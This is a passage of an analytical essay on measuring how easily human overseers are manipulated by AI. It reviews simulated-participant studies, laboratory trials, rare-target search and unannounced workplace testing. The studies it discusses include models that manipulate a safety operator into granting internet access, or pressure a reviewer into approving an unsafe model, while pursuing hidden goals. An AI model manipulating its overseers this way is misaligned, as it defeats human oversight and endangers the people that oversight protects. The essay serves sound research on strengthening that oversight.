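In their simulations, Wachowiak and colleagues prompted the target model to make a decision based on a conversation. They also gave it a persona, with high, medium or low scores on five personality traits and answers to questions about programming, chatbots and investing. After eight turns, they told the model that the conversation was over and asked it for one of a few fixed answers, such as granting or denying access. A program then searched the reply for one of those answers.

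Some of the 14 scenarios are closer to overseeing an AI than most of what the researchers tried with people. In one, a confined AI asks its safety operator for unrestricted internet access, so the scenario is an AI-box game between two models. In another, a lead researcher presses a safety reviewer to approve a model with three unresolved safety problems.

The persona can partly determine the result. The manipulator succeeded in 24.5% to 50% of conversations, depending on the personality profile. Akbulut and colleagues went further and wrote into their personas whether the participant tends to accept or resist the AI's suggestions. That suited their purpose of seeing what the manipulating model would write. If they had counted how often the simulated participants gave way, the result would have depended heavily on how many were instructed to be agreeable.

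*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) lists other choices that affect simulated behaviour, including the model, the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. A researcher can keep adjusting such choices until the simulation matches a known human result, much as Mixon could have done with his descriptions of Milgram's experiment. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) takes its title from this problem.

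### Comparing 34.7% with 65.4%

Without a warning system, the manipulator succeeded in 34.7% of the simulated conversations and 65.4% of the conversations with people. This does not show that people are twice as easy to manipulate as language models, because the scenarios and manipulators also differed. The people faced four scenarios and the models 14, and success rates varied greatly between scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash was the manipulator in every conversation with a person, whereas the 34.7% is an average over seven model families, in each of which the most capable model tried to manipulate the least capable.

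The simulated figure of 34.7% is also less precise than the number of conversations suggests, because only seven models played the targets. Running thousands more conversations would improve the estimate for those seven models but add little to what we know about people.

Wachowiak and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using the four scenarios from the human study with the same manipulator and the same warden (the model that gave the warnings). No single target model predicted people's decisions well, because each model's decisions varied too little between runs. Averaging over several models helped. Without warnings, the manipulator's average success rates were then close to those against people in the hiring, investing and board pitch scenarios, although the models were somewhat harder to manipulate overall. The simulation did worst on file access, the scenario most like oversight.

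The simulation was also misleading about the effect of the warnings. Simulated targets followed the warden's advice extremely closely, but the warnings had a similar effect on people only in the investment scenario. The researchers conclude that their simulations can be used to stress-test and compare warning systems, but do not replace human studies for estimating how easily people are manipulated.

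### Simulated participants change the manipulator

Akbulut and colleagues found that a simulated participant also affects what the manipulating model writes. The table shows the share of the model's messages that contained manipulative cues in the policy conversations.

| Instructions to the AI | With real people | With simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue a hidden goal using manipulative cues | 30.3% | 64.5% |
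| Pursue a hidden goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The simulation ranked the two sets of instructions correctly, but both rates were more than double those with human participants. The researchers think this is probably because real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation. For example, half of the personas had instructions to resist, and a model may turn to guilt or fear when argument isn't working. A developer who used simulated users to estimate how often its model manipulates people could therefore be wrong by a factor of two, even though it tested the real model.

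### Simulated users make different mistakes

Other researchers have compared simulated and real users, though not in conversations with a manipulator. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play customers who ask an AI agent to change or return orders. They chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, measured by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer. They recruited nine groups of people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, most with about 40 members, and gave each person four tasks.

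With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the average for simulated customers, which was 50% by design. Within a given level of difficulty, however, the human and simulated success rates differed by about 15 percentage points on average. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with only 39% of people.

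Part of the first gap is probably an artefact, because the researchers graded each task on only five simulated attempts, and a task can fail five times through bad luck. But luck does not explain the second gap. The agent averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks with simulated customers, so more attempts at those tasks should, if anything, have raised the simulated rate.

The simulation's average error was 11.7 points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Using a different model to play the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to nine points.

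Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The customer was responsible for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers. People misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. The researchers found that simulated customers made fewer of these mistakes, which are much of what a study of human oversight needs to capture.

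### Large effects and small ones

A simulation that gets the rates wrong might still show correctly what raises or lowers them. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested this by using language models to repeat an earlier study of 50 people. Participants saw only the opening of an AI's answer, which sounded confident, fairly confident or unsure. They then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. The questions covered five subjects.

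In the most accurate simulation, the rates of reliance were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. It reproduced the main result, that people rely more on answers that sound confident, but the effect was much too small. The gap in reliance between confident and unsure answers was about 77 points for people and about 32 points in the simulation.

The simulation did worse on the small differences between subjects such as mathematics and law, where its estimates were off by 8.3 points on average. Wang and Hu calculate that a second human study of the same size would be off by about 3.5 points, and that assuming no difference between subjects would be off by 4.6.

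Varied personas did not solve the problem. For one model, they reduced the error in the rates from 37.8 to 20 points but increased the error in the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2 points. The researchers tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better. The human results also come from a single small study.

### Simulated users who know too much

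Resistance is the behaviour that matters most for oversight. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examines 1,777 real conversations in which ChatGPT had clearly challenged or endorsed a view the user had stated. It compares each user's actual reply with one that a GPT model wrote in the user's place.

Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The simulated users pushed back after 27.1% of both.

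The difference is clearer when the conversations are split by whether another language model judged the chatbot's position correct. The table shows how often users pushed back.

| Chatbot's reply | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly challenges the user | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Wrongly challenges the user | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorses a correct view | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorses a wrong view | 12.2% | 58.1% |

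Real users mostly objected when the chatbot disagreed with them, while simulated users mostly objected when it was wrong, even if that meant attacking the view they were supposed to hold. Huang compares this to an expert checking facts. Telling the model to use only knowledge the user had shown made it less likely to attack its own view, but it still disputed the chatbot's incorrect challenges almost as often.

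This is a serious problem for simulating overseers. If a manipulator makes a false technical claim, a model playing the overseer may reject it using knowledge a real overseer lacks. Such knowledge could also explain the poor match on file access, where the person is supposed to be non-technical but the model playing him has plenty of information about home directories.

The result varies by model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested on about 200 of the conversations, distinguished challenges from endorsements about as well as real users did, but it pushed back after 50% of challenges, while real users did so after 21%. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did the labelling and because the chatbot's challenges and endorsements came up in different kinds of conversation.

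Models also differ from people in which arguments persuade them. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used replies from an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. Eight models played the original posters and judged 3,016 pairs of replies, each containing one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. They misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies, compared with about half for random guessing. They gave too little weight to emotional appeals, which many forms of manipulation rely on. The models also agreed with each other much more than with people, so averaging their responses will not remove the errors they share.

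### Predicting belief change from a conversation

A model might do better if it only had to predict a real person's response. For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected 1,035 conversations in which people asked an AI for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness or investing. In some, the AI had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on it. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then gave four language models each conversation and the first rating, and had them predict the second.

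The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions carried some information about how people changed. But they were off by about 14 to 17 points on average. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have given a root-mean-square error of roughly 22. The best model only reduced this to about 20. Some models tended to predict too much change and others too little, although these biases were under three points. Adding people's personality scores and demographic details did not consistently improve the predictions.

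This was easier than simulating a participant, because the models could read what the person had said. It should be harder to predict, before a conversation takes place, whether an overseer will give way.

Shen and colleagues also tried several existing methods for detecting manipulation in text. A general rating of persuasiveness correlated weakly (0.14) with how much people's beliefs changed, and the other scores had almost no relationship to it. Even a simulation that reproduces manipulative language convincingly may therefore be a poor guide to how that language affects people.

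### What simulations are good for

Defenders of simulated participants can accept all this and still use simulations to prepare a human study. Wachowiak and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Flash as their manipulator because in simulations it had pursued hidden goals well and stayed in character. But they also ran a pilot with 23 people to check that the scenarios were easy to understand.

Simulations can also reveal rules that bias the outcome. If simulated overseers approve a request even without a manipulator, researchers should look for a flaw in the scenario before paying anyone to take part.

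A third use is to rank designs. In the simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, the manipulator's success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden explained its concerns than when it only signalled a risk. This suggests an answer to a question their human study left open, but the content of a warning may matter less to people, because the simulated targets followed advice very closely. A failure would be more informative, since a warning that does not help even a model that follows advice closely is a poor candidate for an expensive human study.

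The choice of simulated target can also change which AI models appear most persuasive, as Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They built a target that keeps explicit probabilities for several related beliefs and updates them after each message. Another language model rated this target's behaviour about as human-like as that of real participants, and much more human-like than that of an ordinary prompted model. Better simulations are therefore possible, but a high rating from a language model does not show that they predict what people will do.

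How much a simulation can support depends on the claim:

| Claim | What a simulation can contribute |
|---|---|
| A model will try to manipulate an overseer when instructed to | Direct evidence, but not a reliable rate of manipulative messages to people |
| A language model acting as overseer can be manipulated | Direct evidence about that model, since it is not standing in for a person |
| One warning protects human overseers better than another | A reason to test the more promising warning first |
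| Some human overseers would give way | A reason to run the test with people |
| A given share of human overseers would give way or resist | Very little without matching results from people |

It is risky to correct a simulation by running a few scenarios with people and adjusting the rest to match. In the comparison by Wachowiak and colleagues, people and models gave similar results in hiring, so a correction based on hiring would have left most of the error in file access.

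## From the experiment to real oversight

We can apply the results of a sound experiment with human participants to overseers only if their work resembles the experiment in the ways that matter. This is the fourth premise of the argument, and critics often attack it simply by calling the experiments artificial. In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook answered that complaint about laboratory research in general. He argued that researchers may want to test what a theory predicts for the laboratory itself, or to show "what can occur, even if it rarely does", and that they often do not intend to predict everyday life from their results. Few people will ever meet an authority who orders them to hurt someone, as W. W. Norton's *The Criteria of Sound Research* points out, but Milgram's study still helps explain why people have obeyed such orders.

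Mook thought that artificial conditions could even strengthen a generalisation. Suppose volunteers approve an AI's harmful request though they could refuse with one click and nobody would mind. Refusing is harder for an overseer whose manager is waiting for the work, so the volunteers' approvals are a good reason to expect that some overseers would approve too.

This defends the claim that some overseers would give way, but not the use of a laboratory rate, high or low, as a forecast.

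### Two kinds of realism

In 1968 Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith distinguished two kinds of realism in experiments. An experiment has "mundane realism" if its events resemble ordinary life, and "experimental realism" if it absorbs its participants. Greenwood wanted the second kind, and Milgram's study had a great deal of it but little mundane realism.

Experiments on AI vary in how closely they resemble real situations and how much they engage participants. In the hiring experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, the coding agent's request for file access looks much like one that programmers see at work, but a volunteer with no files at risk may not care about it. The AI-box game held Datawitch's attention for four hours, but it doesn't resemble a company's approval process.

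Much of the work of overseeing a real AI is likely to be dull. An operator may approve hundreds of harmless requests before a manipulative one arrives, and may miss it out of boredom. An experiment in which every conversation is interesting leaves out that boredom. Researchers usually try to make their experiments more absorbing, but this could be a mistake when they are studying oversight.

### When manipulation is rare

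Half of the advisers in the hiring experiment were manipulative, as were ten of the 28 exchanges in the *AI Watchdog* study. Real overseers may meet manipulation far less often, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people doing an artificial baggage-screening task were four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of the images contained one as when 50% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a similar pattern in a baggage-screening game, where players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

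Professionals doing their own jobs show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added mammogram. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, knowing they were in a study.

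| | During normal work | In a known study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, so those seven were visible. The difference in how many healthy cases they flagged could be due to chance, but it fits the usual result of such experiments. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report one.

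That is often sensible. Suppose an overseer flags 90% of manipulative requests and mistakenly flags 5% of honest ones. If half the requests are manipulative, about 95% of her flags are right. If one request in 1,000 is manipulative, fewer than 2% of her flags are right. In that second case, she and the colleagues whose work she holds up will learn that her suspicions are nearly always wrong.

Evans and colleagues could not separate the effect of rarity from that of knowing about the study. They argue that participants should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have made the difference smaller. But real oversight would differ from an experiment on AI manipulation in both ways, so the combined effect is the relevant one.

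Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that many misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that some had responded too fast. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributed most of the misses among its 60 participants to wandering attention. An overseer could fail by responding too fast or by letting their attention wander.

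These experiments had people search for objects in pictures, and conversations may be different. A manipulator that keeps pressing its case may arouse suspicion, which an object in a picture can't do. Volunteers who never learn which advisers were dishonest also can't adjust to how common dishonesty is. Still, experiments full of manipulation probably make people look more vigilant than they would be at work, especially when researchers tell them to watch for it.

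### Second thoughts, colleagues and training

In most experiments, participants make one final decision at a fixed point. Fleck and Mitroff's result suggests that this exaggerates failure when a real overseer could reverse her decision, for example by withdrawing access an hour after granting it. The exaggeration is smaller when the damage is immediate, since she cannot take back data that the AI has already sent elsewhere.

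Colleagues should help too, but the evidence is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into screening did not improve detection over having a second person read each scan, so a second reader looks like the simpler safeguard. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in the laboratory, and having two people search together did not help them find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also produced more false alarms.

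A second overseer helps most if her mistakes are independent of the first one's. If each independently misses 30% of bad requests, only 9% will get past both. But if both rely on the AI's explanation, they may miss nearly the same 30%. An experiment with a single overseer therefore exaggerates the danger only to the extent that real colleagues check requests for themselves.

Training and experience don't guarantee effective oversight either. The radiologists had five to 30 years of experience. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people warned that the AI made errors said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't warned. But people can notice that an AI makes errors and still miss a particular one, and the warned group did not estimate a significantly higher error rate.

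### Workload and newer models

A volunteer usually does one short session, whereas airport security officers inspect X-ray images for hours each week, and airports measure how well they do it. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-month study at an international airport in which 22 officers worked for up to 60 minutes without a break instead of the usual 20. The share of threats they detected fell over the session only when the workload was high. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, officers under a high workload detected 94% of threats at first but 87% after half an hour, so their misses roughly doubled.

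Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 decisions by 1,482 officers over two years. Officers did slightly better in a quiet room than beside the passengers, and slightly worse as time passed and work piled up. These effects were small compared with the differences between individual officers.

Short experiments with rested volunteers therefore probably underestimate how often overseers fail, though perhaps not by much. Differences between overseers may matter more, because if any one of many can approve a dangerous request, the average failure rate is a poor guide to how often the least careful one fails.

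Newer models may also manipulate better than those in the experiments, although Gemini 3 Pro did not change minds significantly more than its predecessor on most measures. This possibility casts more doubt on reassuring results than on alarming ones, because a better model can presumably persuade the people a weaker one persuaded, and perhaps others. Overseers may also get better tools, such as the warning systems that Wachowiak and colleagues tested.

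### Oversight that fails without a manipulator

Overseers, like the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers, also approve bad work when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler checking task with 2,784 people recruited online. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand to control the errors. They scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

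Participants judged about two thirds of the figures correctly, when guessing would have given half. How many errors they caught depended on the type:

| Error in the figure | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip in the number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real number from the table, but for the wrong year or type of emission | About 77% |
| A number that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

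The definitions stayed at the bottom of the screen throughout. People also rejected correct figures. Just 21% accepted one that was correct only under a distinction few participants knew.

Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. The extra effort led them to reject significantly fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures by mistake. Their accuracy was slightly higher than the other participants' (68% against 66%), but no different once the researchers controlled for other factors. Refusing an AI's request at work usually takes more effort than typing a number, because the overseer may have to justify the delay and find another way to get the job done. An experiment that lets people refuse with one click therefore probably underestimates how often they would approve requests at work.

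A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong didn't matter either, but working through three tables is very different from working with a system for months. People who liked AI and automation missed more errors than sceptics did. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference.

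In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) found that professionals made similar mistakes. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The suggested mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

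When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' marks were further from the fair mark if it was labelled as coming from an AI. The researchers reported an increase of 22%, or 0.3 of a point, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.2 of a point, or about 14%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

The averages also show a bigger problem that has little to do with AI. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the 5 were about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average in the harsh version and 1.9 in the lenient one, although they could work out the fair mark from the list. Leaving the 5 unchanged would have put them three points off. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so we can't tell how much of the error came from the suggestion and how much from the teachers' own marking habits.

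Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers read strictness as a sign of competence. This is tentative, because it rests on ratings the teachers gave after marking. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* stresses that younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers were the most likely to defer to a harsh AI. Goulas and colleagues are more careful, because some of their comparisons between groups are too imprecise to establish a difference.

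### Telling manipulation from ordinary error

Overseers often fail without being manipulated, so a bad approval is weak evidence of manipulation, especially when people often make the same mistake on their own. Beck's participants missed 69% of the errors that broke the definitions. If manipulation raised that to, say, 80%, a miss would be only about 1.2 times as likely with manipulation as without it. The same participants missed 18% of the simple slips. If manipulation raised that to 60%, a miss would be about 3.3 times as likely. Experiments on manipulation should therefore include some decisions that people usually get right on their own.

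The same problem would arise after a real incident. Investigators who found that an operator had approved a harmful request would need to know how often operators approve similar requests without encouragement from the AI. The harm is the same whether or not manipulation caused the approval, but the remedy differs, because training people to recognise manipulation will not help an operator who doesn't understand what the permission allows.

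### Unannounced tests at work

An organisation can measure its own failure rate by testing people without telling them when. Airports routinely do this with a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The system then shows the officer that the threat was a test, whether they reported it or missed it. Airports use the scores to find officers who need more training. Under EU rules, many airports must retrain officers who score too low and let them return only after they pass a test.

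*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of these projected threats. The researchers then asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images. About 34% looked unrealistic, for example because the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay where no attacker would hide it. Officers may recognise such an image as a test, so the 88% may overstate how well they would detect real threats.

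Other results on baggage screening are much worse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% from other research. That figure is the top of a range from different studies, so it doesn't contradict the 88%, but it shows that the result depends heavily on the test.

Regular testing also changes how officers perform, because they encounter threats more often and get feedback. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that such tests helped people find rare targets, but mostly the kinds the tests contained. Overseers who are regularly tested on familiar kinds of manipulation may therefore get better at spotting those kinds but stay poor at spotting new ones.

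Simulated phishing is closer to manipulation because the message tries to influence its reader. Most of the students Jagatic and colleagues tested responded when the message seemed to come from a friend. But most phishing emails are single messages, whereas an AI that works with an overseer for months can reply to her doubts.

The same approach could work for AI oversight. A company could add test requests to the queue its staff review, some harmless and some they should refuse, and block the harmful ones from taking effect even if approved. This would measure how often staff make mistakes in their real workplace without manipulation. The company could then add a second set of requests, identical except that an AI makes misleading arguments for them, to measure how many more mistakes staff make when manipulated.

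A precise answer would require many such requests. Evans and colleagues found a 30% miss rate with 50 cancers, which is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 44%. Adding requests faster would help, but it would also make bad requests unrealistically common.

### What unannounced tests may do to people

The medical and airport studies obtained consent while keeping the tests a surprise. All 14 radiologists agreed in writing to take part but did not know which cases were tests. The researchers gave the old mammograms used as tests fictitious names and stepped in when a radiologist tried to file a final report of an abnormality. In the airport study by Buser and colleagues, staff rescreened every bag that had carried a false threat. The national aviation authority allowed the study on condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped at once if security was in danger.

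Testing staff with manipulation is harder to justify than testing them with a false image. Being frightened or shamed into an approval by an AI is unpleasant in a way that failing to spot a projected weapon is not. Akbulut and colleagues would count that experience as a harm even if the approval had no effect. Such a test is more acceptable if staff give general consent in advance, know what kinds of pressure to expect, and can withdraw.

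But employees may not feel free to refuse. Kelman worried about researchers' power over participants, and employers have more power over their staff. If low scores can affect someone's job, the test is also no longer just research. Researchers could reduce the pressure by keeping individual results from managers, but then the company could not use them to decide who needs retraining.

Frequent tests could also weaken the oversight they measure. Staff who suspect that an odd request is a test may refuse it to protect their score, or approve it because they assume nothing real is at stake.

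### What a convincing study would report

Two papers give advice on randomised trials of how AI affects human performance. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running such trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out five principles and 33 guidelines. Most of the advice also applies to trials of manipulation, though neither paper is specifically about it.

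Kelly and colleagues want researchers to state which people, tasks and settings each result covers. Researchers studying overseers would have to report the overseers' training and workload, whether they could consult anyone or postpone a decision, and how often the AI tried to manipulate them. Since Google DeepMind's results varied between topics and countries, researchers who study British volunteers discussing investments should not claim that their results cover engineers in India who approve code.

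It would also have to identify the AI exactly, including its version, instructions and settings. Paskov and colleagues recommend using a fixed version, because a model may otherwise change during a trial, so that early and late participants face different systems.

The comparison group needs as much care. If overseers normally use an AI assistant to check requests, a comparison group without one does not represent current practice. If some members of the group secretly ask a chatbot for advice, the measured effect of the manipulator may be wrong. Researchers should monitor whether this happens and whether overseers in different groups talk to each other.

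Kelly and colleagues also warn against outcomes that are easy to score but don't measure the ability being studied. The number of approvals is one such outcome. Rare threats and extra effort both made people less willing to raise an alarm, and researchers who counted only missed threats would mistake this reluctance for worse judgement. Researchers should report both how many harmful requests overseers approved and how many harmless ones they refused.

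Many trials are too small to detect anything but large effects. The median trial that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. Suppose half of them face a manipulator, each makes one decision, and 50% of the comparison group approve a bad request. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the manipulator's effect only if the manipulator raised approvals by at least about 25 percentage points. For new causal claims, Kelly and colleagues recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, which would require a rise of about 31 points. The main result of the teacher experiment meets that threshold with the researchers' full set of adjustments (p = 0.003) but not without them (p = 0.022).

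Finally, outsiders must be able to check the work. Kelly and colleagues describe increasing levels of openness, in which researchers disclose what they did and share their data and materials, then an independent party verifies both, and then other researchers repeat the analysis or the study. The teams behind three of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed did not expect to publish, for commercial or security reasons. A developer may likewise have good reason not to publish conversations in which its model manipulated people. It could still let an independent auditor read them, rerun the analysis and publish a verdict.
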